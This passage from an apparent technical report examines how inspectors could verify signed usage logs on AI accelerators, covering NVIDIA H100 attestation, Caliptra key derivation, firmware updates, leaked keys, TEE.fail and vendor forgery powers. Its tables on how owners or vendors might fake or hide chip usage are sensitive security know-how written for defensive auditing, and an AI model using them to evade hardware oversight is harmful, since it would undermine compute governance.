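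A sensible design would use both methods. The chip would sign the chain every hour and also produce a report containing the latest hash whenever the inspector sends a random number. The inspector would check that hash against the log, and the report's other measurements against reference values.

### How NVIDIA's software checks an H100

No public design does all of this on an AI accelerator, but NVIDIA's process for checking an H100 covers the attestation part. The steps below combine Gu and colleagues' account, NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* (a list of the results its software reports) and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*.

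1. The verifier generates a 32-byte random number.
2. It fetches the certificate chain, stops if there are not exactly five certificates, and checks the chain against its own copy of NVIDIA's root and NVIDIA's online revocation service.
3. It sends the random number to the GPU through the driver and receives a signed report.
4. It checks the report's signature, the random number, and whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report.
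5. It reads two version numbers from the report, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS (the start-up firmware on the GPU board), and downloads NVIDIA's reference values for both.
6. It checks the format, certificates and signature of each reference file, again using a root certificate that it already holds.
7. It compares the report's 64 measurement records with the reference values.

Each record contains a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. If any record doesn't match a value NVIDIA allows for it, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. NVIDIA's results also show whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off, and an inspector should require both.

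The "driver" reference values probably describe the GPU firmware that comes with the driver, since the driver itself runs on the owner's computer. Gu and colleagues explain that driver releases usually include firmware for the GPU's system processor. A matching value therefore may not prove that the owner's copy of the driver is unmodified.

For the revocation check in step 2, NVIDIA's *API Documentation* gives a sample command that turns off both the signature check on the server's answer and the random number that proves the answer is new. This may be convenient for testing a connection, but if an inspector used the command over the owner's network, the owner could replay an old answer from before NVIDIA revoked the certificate. NVIDIA's results list the signature and random number checks separately, and the inspector should require both to pass.

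The certificates for reference files also expire sooner than device certificates. Intel's attestation service can check NVIDIA GPUs, and Intel (2026) published a sample result for GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. The device certificates in it expire in 9999, but the certificates for the reference files expire in October and December 2027. An inspector checking a 2027 log in 2030 may therefore find that the GPU's chain is valid but the reference file's certificate has expired. To prepare for this, the inspector should save the reference files and the revocation answers when the log arrives, along with a trusted record of the date.

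Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so checking 100,000 chips once would take 12,500 requests. Each response includes an overall pass or fail and a separate result for each GPU. An inspector has to match the separate results to the declared chips, because otherwise one genuine GPU could supply the report for another.

The reference values and revocation answers come from NVIDIA, even when the verifier runs on the inspector's own computer. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a local system that keeps copies of both for sites without an internet connection. The system is available by agreement with NVIDIA.

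For chips that follow the DICE certificate format, a verifier also has to check a set of flags and a mask that shows which flags are meaningful. The Trusted Computing Group defines the flags, which warn, for example, that a device is open to debugging, vulnerable to replay or not measured after loading. If the debug flag and its mask bit are both off, the debug state is unknown, and a verifier that ignores the mask would record it as safe.

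### Checking the log itself

Once the inspector has established which chip and firmware hold the signing key, the log needs its own checks:

1. Check that the signing key's certificate leads to the chip's identity key, and compare its measurement with the reference values.
2. Compare the identifier in the entries with the certificate and the owner's declared list.
3. Check the signature on the last entry of each hour.
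4. Recalculate the hashes back to the latest one accepted at the previous inspection.
5. Confirm that entry numbers rise by one, that the total never falls, and that the owner can explain every restart.
6. Match the random numbers to the times when the inspector sent them and received the entries.
7. Check that the total never rises faster than the chip can work. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the limit is 6 × 10¹⁶ a minute.

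The fourth check must start from a hash that the inspector saved earlier. Otherwise, an owner who could still obtain valid signatures could replace the whole chain with a new, consistent one. The latest entry must also contain a recent random number, because an owner could leave off the last few days and the shorter log would have no gap.

### Firmware is attested, usage is not

The H100's attestation process covers firmware and configuration. NVIDIA's current list of attestation results includes certificates, versions, measurements, the random number and security settings, but no count of operations, hours of use or restarts. A GPU could pass every check and then run either permitted or forbidden work, and the report would be the same.

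No shipped AI accelerator appears to sign records of its own use. NVIDIA's documentation doesn't describe such a record, which fits Ansari's finding that on-chip meters lack working prototypes.

The nearest shipped example is probably on Intel's Xeon server processors, which are general-purpose CPUs. Intel's On Demand service offered extra features on them for a one-time fee or a metered charge. The Linux kernel has been able to read a "meter certificate" from these processors since version 6.2. According to the kernel source code, the certificate contains the processor's identification number, a counting unit, and a 32-bit counter for each feature.

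The record also has a field called "signature", but at 32 bits it is far too short for a cryptographic signature and is probably a format marker. Intel may authenticate the record in some other way. The counters also measure paid features, so they would be of little use for estimating the size of a training run.

TechPowerUp's *Intel Kills Pay-to-Use "Software Defined Silicon" Initiative* reports that Intel has since quietly dropped the service, and that large cloud companies saw little sense in paying again for silicon they had already bought. They objected to the fee, so their reaction is weak evidence of whether they would accept metering for a regulator. On Demand suggests that a vendor can ship a processor with usage counters, but not that those counters would resist tampering by a state that owns the chip.

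### Telling fraud from accident

Some failures on 100,000 chips will be innocent. The table gives possible explanations for the main ones and what an inspector could do next.

| What the inspector finds | Possible accident | Possible fraud | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid signature | Damaged file or software bug | Altered entry or report | Fetch another copy |
| Wrong random number | Mixed-up replies | Replay of an old report | Send a new number |
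| No reply | Network or driver fault | Chip running other firmware | Retry, then compare the boot count and total |
| Revoked certificate | Vendor's precaution | Use of a leaked key | Ask the vendor for the reason and date |
| No reference values | Service fault or unlisted version | Unapproved firmware | Keep the report and get the file later |
| Wrong measurement | Development mode, unsupported version or hardware repair | Altered firmware or settings | Find out which record differs |
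| Missing entries | Lost file | Deletion | Ask for the originals and check their hashes |
| Skipped boot count | Crash during start-up | Start with other firmware | Compare the total and power records |
| Two versions of one entry | Chip lost power before saving | Restored log memory | Examine the chip |

NVIDIA wrote its troubleshooting guide for customers who want a GPU to pass. For several failures, NVIDIA recommends trying again, reinstalling the driver or using another version. Because the driver package can also supply the GPU's firmware, reinstalling it may remove the altered program that caused the failure. An inspector should therefore save the original report, certificates and log before anyone tries a repair.

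Repeating a check helps to identify temporary faults. Intel warns that its service returns an error if NVIDIA's is slow or unavailable, and that the random number may expire during a long delay. A new request after the outage should succeed. But a successful retry proves only that the GPU is in a good state now, and doesn't account for the time when the GPU failed to reply.

Lost entries are easier to resolve because the log is a chain. If the owner has a backup, the inspector can hash the recovered entries and compare the result with the hash in the next surviving entry. A match shows that the recovered entries are the originals. Without a backup, the inspector can still use the running totals on either side of the gap to calculate how much work the chip did in between, if the meter kept running.

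The hardest cases are when the meter may also have stopped. One unexplained hour on one chip is trivial, but an owner could deliberately cause the same loss on every chip. If 100,000 chips each lost one hour a day for 30 days, they could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed, which exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The inspector should therefore add up unexplained hours across the whole fleet and count them as full-speed work unless other evidence, such as power records, shows otherwise. The inspector then doesn't have to prove intent, and an honest owner has good reason to keep backups.

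### A memory repair that looked like tampering

NVIDIA has documented a case in which a harmless change to a GPU made attestation fail. Some GPUs in the H100's generation develop a fault in one of the channels that connect them to their memory. To avoid replacing the GPU, NVIDIA introduced a repair that burns fuses to turn off the faulty channel permanently. The repair happens during diagnostics before a customer returns the GPU, which can then keep working normally.

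The repair also changes the GPU's measurements. Drivers before r550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate, so a repaired GPU fails attestation with a measurement mismatch. NVIDIA says this is not a security vulnerability and advises customers to upgrade. The title of its advisory gives 550.90.12 as the last affected version, but the advisory also lists 550.113, so an inspector should go by the upgrade instruction and treat any driver before r550.127.05 as affected.

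A dishonest owner could use the advisory as an excuse for altered firmware. Upgrading the driver alone wouldn't rule this out, because the upgrade could replace the altered firmware and let the GPU pass. A better test is to save the failed report, upgrade the driver and confirm that the GPU passes, then reinstall a clean copy of the old version. The fuses are permanent, so a repaired GPU should fail again with the same values in the same records. If altered firmware caused the original failure, the GPU should pass with the clean copy.

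This test requires knowing which records differed. Version 1.0 of NVIDIA's remote verification results included the mismatched records and their values. In NVIDIA's listing, versions 2.0 and 3.0 give only an overall success or failure for the measurements. An inspector who keeps only the newer results can't compare the two failures, which is another reason to save the full report.

A vendor designing a chip for usage logs could prevent most of this confusion by publishing the permitted measurements before it starts repairs. It could also issue a signed statement for each repaired chip, giving the repair date and the channels it turned off. The inspector could then expect the mismatch from that date on, and investigate any earlier mismatch or any difference in a record that the repair shouldn't affect.

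## Handling firmware updates, new owners and leaked keys

An accelerator may stay in service for years, and in that time the vendor may release new firmware, the owner may sell the chip, or somebody may steal its keys. The log has to continue through updates and sales. After a key theft, the inspector has to work out which entries are still reliable.

### What an update changes

Suppose chip A has run the approved firmware *F*1 for 5,000 hours and signed an entry every hour with its key A1. The vendor then releases *F*3, which fixes a bug. (*F*2 was the altered firmware that halved every count.) The owner installs *F*3 and restarts the chip.

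| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | H(*F*1) | H(*F*3) |
| Signing key | A1 | A3 |
| Certificate for the signing key | Contains H(*F*1) | Contains H(*F*3) |
| Device identity key and its certificate | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Log | Ends at entry 5,000 | Resumes at entry 5,001, which contains the hash of entry 5,000 |

The inspector can tie entry 5,001 to chip A because the certificates for A1 and A3 lead to the same device identity key. The hash of entry 5,000 prevents the owner from using the update to drop the last few days of the log. The usual checks on the boot count, running total and measurement still apply.

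*F*3 needs the last hash and the running total to continue the log, so the chip has to store them where both *F*1 and *F*3 can read them. If *F*1 encrypted them with a key tied to its own measurement, *F*3 couldn't decrypt them and would have to start a new log.

Chip A can use A1 again only if it returns to the old firmware, F1. If entry 5,002 is signed with A1, either the owner has reinstalled F1 or somebody has copied the key.

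On a Caliptra chip, updating the metering firmware changes only the leaf key, but updating the first measured code changes every firmware-bound key. CHIPS Alliance allows updates without a restart for the runtime firmware but not for the first measured code, because a new key for that code would require secrets that the chip erases during start-up. Keeping those secrets available would create a weakness.

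A firmware update without a restart can change the leaf key twice, because the chip mixes its update history since power-on into that key. The next time the chip is powered off and on, it starts directly with the new version, without that history, so the leaf key changes again even though the firmware is the same. An inspector who didn't expect the second change might mistake it for tampering.

Caliptra can calculate the leaf public key that a chip will have after a restart. The old firmware could include that key in its last log entry, so that the old key directly signs the new one. This works only if Caliptra's own firmware stays the same, because one version can't obtain another version's secret.

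Parts of an accelerator can also restart separately. Caliptra counts each component's restarts and adds the component's measurement to a cumulative record each time. If the metering firmware starts as version 1, restarts once, moves to version 2 and then restarts twice, the record covers measurements of versions 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, in that order. The owner's event log needs only two lines, one for each version, giving the counter value at which that version began. The inspector fills in the restarts from the counter and recalculates the record.

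### Stopping a return to flawed firmware

The vendor's signature on *F*1 remains valid even after someone finds a security flaw in *F*1. To stop owners from reinstalling it, the vendor gives each release a security version number (SVN), which it raises when a release fixes a security flaw. Caliptra's start-up code refuses firmware if the SVN in its signed file is lower than a counter in the chip's fuses. If *F*1 has SVN 5 and *F*3 has SVN 6, the chip will never start *F*1 again once the counter reaches 6.

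But the chip will accept both versions until somebody raises the counter. CHIPS Alliance considers it critical that large cloud companies can return to an earlier version if an update causes trouble. A dishonest owner could also do this to run *F*1 temporarily. The inspector should therefore set a minimum version number and a deadline for raising the counter. The certificate for the first measured code contains the firmware's number and the counter's value, so the inspector can check compliance.

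A vendor that manages old firmware versions another way can use a fuse to turn off Caliptra's check for them. Caliptra includes that setting in the measurements, so an inspector who recalculates them will see that the check is off.

CHIPS Alliance requires the counter to support values up to at least 64 and expects vendors to raise it sparingly. A vendor that raised it every month could use up 64 steps in just over five years. Ordinary updates will therefore keep the old number, and an owner can switch between versions that share the same number. The inspector needs the measurement to tell those versions apart.

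Version numbers don't help if somebody steals the vendor's firmware-signing key, because the thief can sign altered firmware with any version number. Caliptra lets a vendor list four ECDSA signing keys in advance, and a chip can revoke one by burning a fuse and then use the next. Even on a chip that hadn't revoked the stolen key, an inspector who compared measurements with the reference values would catch the altered firmware, because its measurement wouldn't match.

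### Old entries from faulty firmware

Suppose somebody discovers on 1 June that *F*1 has had a flaw since 1 January. The signatures on its log entries are still valid, but how far the entries can be trusted depends on the flaw.

- If *F*1 missed a known share of operations, the inspector can correct the totals.
- If the flaw let an attacker control *F*1 while it was running, any entry written since 1 January may be false. The attacker still couldn't change entries whose hashes the inspector had already received.
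- If the flaw leaked A1, a thief can sign entries on any computer, including entries with old numbers. Only entries whose hashes reached the inspector before the leak are safe from forgery.

The inspector usually won't know when somebody first exploited the flaw. Assuming that the chips ran at full speed for all the doubtful hours would be reasonable for a few chips but not for a whole fleet. Over those five months, 100,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, 130 times the EU threshold, so the vendor's mistake would make every large owner a suspect. Power records and other outside evidence seem the only fair way to settle such a case.

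Installing *F*3 gives chip A a key that a thief with A1 can't calculate, if the update replaces the flawed layer. If the flaw leaked the CDI of the first measured code, updating only the runtime firmware isn't enough, because the thief can calculate the new key from the stolen CDI and the new firmware's public measurement. The inspector should therefore check the measurement at every layer, not just the last one.

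The owner should also turn off the power after fixing a serious flaw. According to CHIPS Alliance, a malicious version of the Caliptra firmware could alter the stored measurements of the accelerator's other firmware, and the altered measurements would remain after an update without a restart. The malicious version couldn't erase the evidence that it had run, however.

### Renewing a chip's identity with field entropy

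The chip derives its device identity key from a secret stored in fuses that the factory has locked, so the key can't be changed. If that secret leaks, a firmware update can't replace it.

Caliptra's answer is the owner-renewable key. After delivery, the owner has the chip burn random bits, called field entropy, into reserved fuses. At the next restart, the chip mixes these bits into the key:

owner-renewable secret = KDF(device identity secret, field entropy)

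A thief who copied only the device secret has one of the two inputs needed to calculate the owner-renewable secret. Without the other input, the thief can't calculate that secret or any of the firmware-bound keys, because the chip derives them all from it.

CHIPS Alliance's documents give different layouts for these fuses. The main specification, revision 2.1, describes two 16-byte slots, while the fuse map for version 2.1.1 lists four 8-byte partitions. Both add up to 32 bytes, which matches the 256 bits in CHIPS Alliance's start-up code specification. A designer should follow the 2.1.1 map, but an owner shouldn't burn just one partition at a time. That would add only 64 random bits, and a well-funded thief who already had the device secret might be able to try every combination. Burning two partitions at a time adds 128 bits and leaves enough partitions for one later renewal.

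CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* sets out the steps:

1. The chip's main controller receives an authorised command.
2. The controller passes the request to Caliptra's runtime firmware, the only firmware that can burn these fuses.
3. Caliptra burns the bits and reports success.
4. The controller restarts the subsystem, and the start-up code derives the new key.

Changing the owner-renewable secret can invalidate the chip's record of who owns it, if the chip authenticates that record with a key derived from the secret. To prevent this, the controller has to protect a copy of the record with a temporary key based on the device identity, then authenticate it again with the new key after the restart. CHIPS Alliance warns that skipping this may "brick" the device, meaning it stops working, or force the owner into a recovery procedure.

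### The enrolment rule and its gaps

Burning new random bits, called field entropy, into a chip doesn't protect against a leaked device secret if the verifier still accepts any owner-renewable key with a valid certificate. A thief with the secret can calculate the device identity key and use it to certify an owner-renewable key of their own. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners to burn field entropy when a chip arrives and record the new owner-renewable public key. The owner then accepts only firmware-bound keys whose certificates chain to the recorded key. Any other owner-renewable key is rejected, even if the device identity key signed its certificate, unless the chip is enrolled again.

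The device identity key can't be the only evidence at enrolment, because a thief may already have it. The procedure must keep a remote attacker from answering in the chip's place. For example, staff could read the public key over a direct cable from a chip they have just unpacked.

The rule leaves several cases uncovered:

- A thief may read the fuses after the owner has burned them, for example when the chip goes back to the vendor for repair.
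- A second-hand buyer may find that earlier owners have used all the field entropy. The chip's identity still works, but the buyer can't renew it.
- Burning field entropy is optional. If an owner leaves the fuses blank, a thief with the device secret can calculate the owner-renewable key too.
- Caliptra has no general online service for revoking the certificates of owner-renewable keys.

CHIPS Alliance wrote the rule for owners who want to stop strangers from impersonating their chips. It may not protect an inspector from an owner who controls enrolment.

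### When a chip changes hands

If the owner sells chip A, its firmware-bound keys will change even if the buyer runs *F*3 unmodified, because Caliptra mixes the owner's firmware-signing key into them. If the buyer burns more field entropy, the owner-renewable key changes too. CHIPS Alliance considers this an advantage, since the buyer isn't tied to the seller's identity. An inspector, however, needs to know that both owners' logs came from the same chip, and the device identity key links them.

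The inspector should collect the seller's final log entry and the buyer's first, and compare their running totals. If the total rose while the chip was supposed to be in transit, someone used it. The inspector also has to move the chip from the seller's declared list to the buyer's, or it could end up on neither.

In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the chip's creator or its current owner has to endorse the new owner's keys in a signed file. This prevents an unauthorised person from taking over the chip. A copy of the file could also give an inspector evidence of the sale.

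### Choosing a response to a leaked key

If a chip's device secret or identity key leaks, the inspector can stop accepting that chip, stop accepting everything its factory certified, or accept only keys on an approved list.

| Response | What it stops | Cost to honest owners |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one chip's certificate | Forgeries under that chip's identity | The chip can no longer produce accepted entries, so its owner may have to replace it |
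| Revoke a factory's authority | All false chips certified by that authority | Every genuine chip from the factory needs a new certificate, 100,000 of them in the earlier example |
| Accept only listed keys | False chips that aren't on the list | Each new, replaced or renewed chip has to wait for an update to the list |

Revoking one chip is the least disruptive option, but somebody has to know which key leaked. Revoking a factory's authority makes sense if an intruder could use its HSM to certify false chips, but it is far too broad a response to one stolen key. A list of accepted keys works against false chips that nobody has discovered yet, but not against a thief who has the key of a chip on the list.

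An inspector checking usage logs already needs a list of declared chips, so adding their public keys takes little extra work. A sensible policy would be to use that list every day, revoke individual chips when their keys leak, and revoke an authority only after a break-in at that authority. For owner-renewable keys, CHIPS Alliance similarly lets owners choose between keeping a list and revoking an authority further up the chain.

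If owners lose an expensive chip when they report a leak, they have a reason not to report it. When only the device secret has leaked and the chip has unused field entropy, the owner could keep the chip by burning new bits under supervision, and the inspector could accept the new owner-renewable key directly. A revocation should state when the leak probably happened, so that it doesn't invalidate log entries whose hashes the inspector received before then.

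### TEE.fail and the limits of "up to date"

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the trusted execution environments in server processors that requires physical access to the server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they recovered attestation keys from Intel machines with the status "UpToDate", using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With those keys, they could sign false reports for software running without any protection. One false report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses these environments.

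An "UpToDate" status describes the machine's version and settings. Neither this status nor a high security version number on an accelerator can show that nobody has copied the key.

The researchers also got past checks on NVIDIA GPUs without recovering a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own while their workload ran unprotected. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article, explains that NVIDIA's reports weren't tied to the virtual machine (the isolated software environment) that was supposed to be using the GPU. This gap probably matters less for a usage log, because each entry describes the work of the chip that signed it, but it would matter if an inspector used the reports to establish which GPU had run a particular job.

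Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. The researchers reported the issue to NVIDIA in June 2025, and Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* says NVIDIA had acknowledged it and was preparing a statement. Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the affected hardware, so Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to last for the foreseeable future.

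The vendors' position is reasonable for customers who trust a cloud company to guard its building. An inspector checking usage logs can't rely on that protection, because the owner being inspected controls the building.

The researchers had also built a bot that produced false reports with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation lists so that these reports would fail verification. It asked verifiers to fetch a list issued after 9 November, which was 12 days after the public disclosure. A verifier with an older copy would still accept the reports, as did the sample checking program that came with the bot. An inspector who works offline should therefore set a maximum age for revocation lists.

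Revoking a leaked key doesn't prevent a repeat of the attack. According to the Ritual employee's essay, a factory reset gives an Intel machine a new platform identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one. That helps an honest owner recover, but an owner who extracted the old key can try to extract the new one. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only specific processors known to be in physically secure places. An inspector could do the same with accelerators, but somebody other than the owner would have to vouch that each place is secure.

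### Why Android stopped installing shared keys

Android phones have a longer record of leaked attestation keys. In the older scheme, Google supplied the keys and phone makers installed them in the factory (Google, 2019). A large batch of phones shared each key so that websites and apps couldn't use it to identify one phone.

Some of those keys leaked. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that some manufacturers or suppliers handled key files unencrypted. Anyone who extracted such a file could load it onto other devices, whose attestations looked valid until Google revoked the key. Google's rules forbid unencrypted key files on finished phones, but automated tests can't reliably detect them, so Google relies partly on manufacturers' statements and on audits.

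Google could revoke a leaked key, but this also hurt people with genuine phones, because many services relied on attestation. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) gives this as a reason for the move to remote key provisioning. Under this scheme, each phone generates its own permanent key pair and the factory extracts only the public key. The manufacturer uploads the public keys to Google, which uses them to recognise genuine phones and issue certificates over the internet. The certificates generally last up to two months, and Google can refuse new ones to phones running software that it knows is compromised.

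The permanent key works much like an accelerator's device identity key. In the Android Open Source Project's design, the phone derives a chain of keys from its device secret using DICE. A manufacturer can certify the keys itself instead of uploading them, but it must first pass an audit of its factory's physical security, its certificate authority (CA) and HSM, and its incident response plans. An inspector could reasonably ask for a similar audit of an accelerator vendor's provisioning CA.

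Android took years to move to remote provisioning. Android 12 made it available, and Google planned to require it from Android 13, but A-SIT Plus dates the requirement to Android 15. Phones already in use can't always adopt a new scheme, so an accelerator vendor should choose its certification method before selling the first chip.

Short-lived certificates would limit the damage from a leak on accelerators too. A Caliptra identity certificate lasts until the year 9999, and the certificates for its firmware-bound keys take their dates from the firmware file. The owner's dates override the vendor's, so the vendor can't rely on those certificates expiring to retire flawed firmware. If the vendor issued two-month certificates instead, a leaked attestation key would stop working at the next renewal, unless the thief could renew it too. However, every accelerator would need regular contact with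 the vendor, which an isolated data centre may not allow. If the vendor's service failed or refused to renew a certificate, verifiers would also stop accepting an honest owner's log.

### Signatures that have to last for decades

Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break ECDSA, but an accelerator sold today may still be working in the 2030s, and inspectors may need to check its log even later.

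Recent signatures are safe for now because no such computer exists yet. An inspector who already has an entry's hash could still show in 2040 that nobody had changed the entry, because known quantum attacks don't practically break SHA-384. Entries that the inspector receives only after ECDSA has failed would be much less convincing, because someone could have forged and backdated them that week.

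The random secrets in the fuses are also fairly safe. Quantum search roughly halves their effective length, so 256 bits of field entropy would offer about 128 bits of protection, though a single 8-byte partition would offer only about 32.

The device identity key is harder to protect because the chip can't replace it. Revision 2.0 of the Caliptra specification, which Open Compute Project records date to July 2025, added ML-DSA-87 as an option alongside ECDSA. A chip whose fixed start-up code supports only ECDSA can't gain a quantum-resistant identity key later. Its firmware could derive an ML-DSA key from a CDI and certify it with the ECDSA chain, but the inspector would have to record the new key while ECDSA was still secure. Owners of H100s, which have elliptic-curve identity keys, would need a similar workaround.

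CHIPS Alliance writes in the main specification that each certificate has both kinds of signature, but the provisioning guide lists a separate identity certificate for each kind. If the chains are separate, the inspector has to confirm that they belong to the same chip and require both to pass. If a verifier accepts either chain alone, a forger needs to break only one kind of signature and can choose which.

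Firmware signatures need the same protection, because a forged vendor signature could get altered firmware onto a chip. Caliptra checks each firmware file's ECDSA signature and can also require a signature using either ML-DSA or LMS, a method based only on hash functions. According to CHIPS Alliance, the US government asked for LMS by 2025 in its CNSA 2.0 guidance. An LMS key consists of many one-time keys, and using one of them twice can allow forgeries. Under Caliptra's settings, an LMS key can sign 32,768 (2¹⁵) messages.

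That is ample for firmware releases, and a vendor can have 32 such keys. CHIPS Alliance recommends creating them in HSMs in different parts of the world, presumably so that one accident can't destroy them all. But LMS is a poor choice for usage logs, because a chip that signed every minute would exhaust a key in less than 23 days, and one that signed every hour would do so in under four years. ML-DSA has no such limit, so it is the better choice for log entries despite its larger signatures.

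The vendor's root and provisioning CA also need quantum-resistant keys, or a forger could attack the certificate chain above the chip. Verifiers should obtain the new root key well before quantum computers threaten ECDSA, while the old root's signature can still help show that the new key is genuine.

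## Listing what the vendor could forge

The vendor could forge evidence without stealing a key, as a thief must, or defeating the chip's protections, as a dishonest owner must. It decides how each chip gets its secret, signs the certificates and the firmware, publishes the reference values, and answers queries about revoked keys. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) calls the need to trust such a company the "malicious manufacturer problem". An auditor lists what the vendor could do without assuming that it would.

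| Vendor's power | What the verifier would see | What could contradict it | Does the owner have to help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a copy of the device secret | Valid entries under a real chip's key, signed on another computer | Hashes of the chip's genuine entries, and the running total stored in the chip | Yes to hide use, no to frame the owner |
| Certify a key with no chip behind it | A valid certificate chain for a chip that doesn't exist | Production and shipping records, or a request to see the chip | Yes to hide use, no to frame the owner |
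| Approve firmware that miscounts | A measurement that matches the reference values | Source code, a test job of known size, power records | Only by installing it, perhaps unknowingly |
| Change the unmeasured boot engine | The usual keys, certificates and measurements | Design and update records, or a comparison of the chip's code with a published version | No, if the vendor makes the change before sale |
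| Give false revocation or reference answers | A correctly signed answer | Answers that other verifiers saved | Yes to pass a bad chip, no to reject a good one |
| Open a returned chip | Nothing at first, and later valid entries under its key | Repair records, and hashes of the genuine entries | Only by sending the chip for repair |

Some of these forgeries leave evidence against the vendor. False certificates, firmware files and revocation responses all carry the vendor's signature, so a verifier who keeps a copy can show it to others. Two different reference files signed by the vendor for the same firmware version would prove that something was wrong. But a log entry forged with a copied device secret carries only the chip's signature, so nothing in it points to the vendor.

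### Why a copied secret is hard to rule out

The Trusted Computing Group writes in the DICE specification that the device secret "may be known to the manufacturer or owner", depending on how the factory installs it. The specification also gives the DICE engine exclusive read access to the secret, but that rule covers the copy inside the chip and doesn't forbid a second copy in the vendor's database.

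A vendor with a second copy of a chip's secret (and, on a Caliptra chip, the obfuscation key) could calculate the chip's firmware-bound keys. An inspector who visited the data centre might still miss a forged log, because the chip in the rack holds the certified key. The inspector would have to connect to the chip directly and compare its running total with the log.

Field entropy, which the owner burns into the fuses, weakens the vendor's ability to forge, but CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that it doesn't protect against someone who reads the fuses afterward. So a vendor that kept nothing at the factory might still get everything it needed when the device came in for a single repair. The DICE rules keep the secret from anyone using an open debug port, but the vendor designed the fuses and the test equipment that reads them, so those rules may not stop it.

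A vendor's public statements about which keys it keeps are hard to check. Intel keeps a copy of each SGX processor's provisioning secret, but according to *SinClave* (2023), the processor generates its own seal key, which Intel doesn't know. A customer on Intel's support forum asked how anyone could be sure the seal key was private, since Intel makes the processors. Intel replied that it doesn't keep the key, which may well be true, but the customer had no other evidence.

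According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), the certificate service for AMD's server processors creates each certificate on request and doesn't store it. Each chip's key depends on its firmware versions, so a Milan or Genoa processor could have about 537 million different keys, and a newer Turin processor about 69 billion. AMD is unlikely to have calculated that many public keys for every chip in advance, so its service almost certainly holds the chips' secrets or values derived from them.

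AMD contradicts itself on whether customers can fetch certificates for firmware versions it hasn't released yet. They can according to its integration advice, but according to its list of errors, the service refuses any version above the latest. The inference holds either way, because AMD still certifies keys for firmware newer than the chip.

AMD also offers cloud companies a signing key that doesn't originate in the chip. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that AMD derives this key from a seed it manages for each cloud company, which then installs the key on its processors. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes the service behind the key as a system of hardware security modules (HSMs). These make it harder for an employee to steal a seed, but AMD still controls the HSMs.

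Sakurai assumes that the vendor generally knows the attestation key or the secret it is derived from. That seems too broad, since a chip can generate its own secret. But an inspector can sensibly start from this assumption until a vendor shows otherwise. AMD's and Intel's practices with server processors don't establish what NVIDIA does with the H100.

### Firmware and boot code that pass every check

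If the approved firmware leaves a tenth of all operations out of the usage log, its measurement will still match the reference values. NVIDIA both signs the H100's firmware and publishes its reference values, so if the firmware misreported usage, by mistake or on purpose, the reference file would contain that firmware's measurement.

The H100's security firmware is closed, so outsiders can't read it. Gu and colleagues couldn't determine which processor on the chip produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA named one security processor in a conference talk and a different one in its patents. They also scanned about 4.2 million control-register locations with confidential mode on, and 1,042 still returned non-zero values. They found no public documentation that explains all of these, and asked NVIDIA what the exposed registers do and why they are needed.

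An inspector could run a job with a known number of operations and compare that number with the meter's reading. This would catch firmware that always undercounts. It could miss firmware that undercounts only for one customer, since firmware that writes log entries has access to the chip's identifier and could use it to recognize that customer's chips. Independent power readings are a better check on large fraud, but they are too imprecise to detect a small one.

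A dishonest boot engine is worse because it takes the measurements and because updating it normally leaves every key unchanged. The Trusted Computing Group allows for suppliers, as well as the vendor, to influence the engine on complex chips. An auditor therefore has to ask about suppliers the verifier may never have heard of.

If the engine is in read-only memory, a vendor can change it after production starts only by changing the masks, the templates that the fab uses to print the circuit. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that many people in a company would normally know about a mask change, because it needs several approvals and the company tests for anomalies. That gives some protection against a late change, but less against an engine that the vendor compromised in the original design, since there would be no change to approve.

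### Answers from the vendor's own servers

A vendor that runs the revocation service can report a leaked key as good or an honest chip's key as revoked. The random number in the request proves only that the answer is recent. The vendor could also send one verifier a reference file that nobody else receives, though verifiers who compared their files would have evidence against it.

Delay is harder to judge. Sakurai points out that somebody first has to report a compromised machine to the vendor, which may then take time to publish the revocation. A vendor that deliberately waited a month could say its investigation had taken that long. The auditor needs the dates of both the report and the revocation, and an outside researcher who reported the leak may be the only independent source for the report date.

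### Hiding use, framing an owner and stealing the vendor's keys

The vendor might help an owner hide accelerator use, or frame an innocent owner. An intruder or a dishonest employee might also use the vendor's keys without the vendor's knowledge. These attacks require different powers.

| Situation | Powers that would be enough | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor helps the owner hide use | Firmware that undercounts, or a copied secret or false certificate for each hidden chip | Evidence that neither company controls, such as grid power readings |
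| Vendor frames the owner | Copied secrets, false certificates, or firmware that overcounts | The owner's records, and the hashes and random numbers that the verifier kept |
| Intruder or insider uses the vendor's keys | Whatever the stolen key or access permits | The vendor's logs and staff, if the vendor cooperates |

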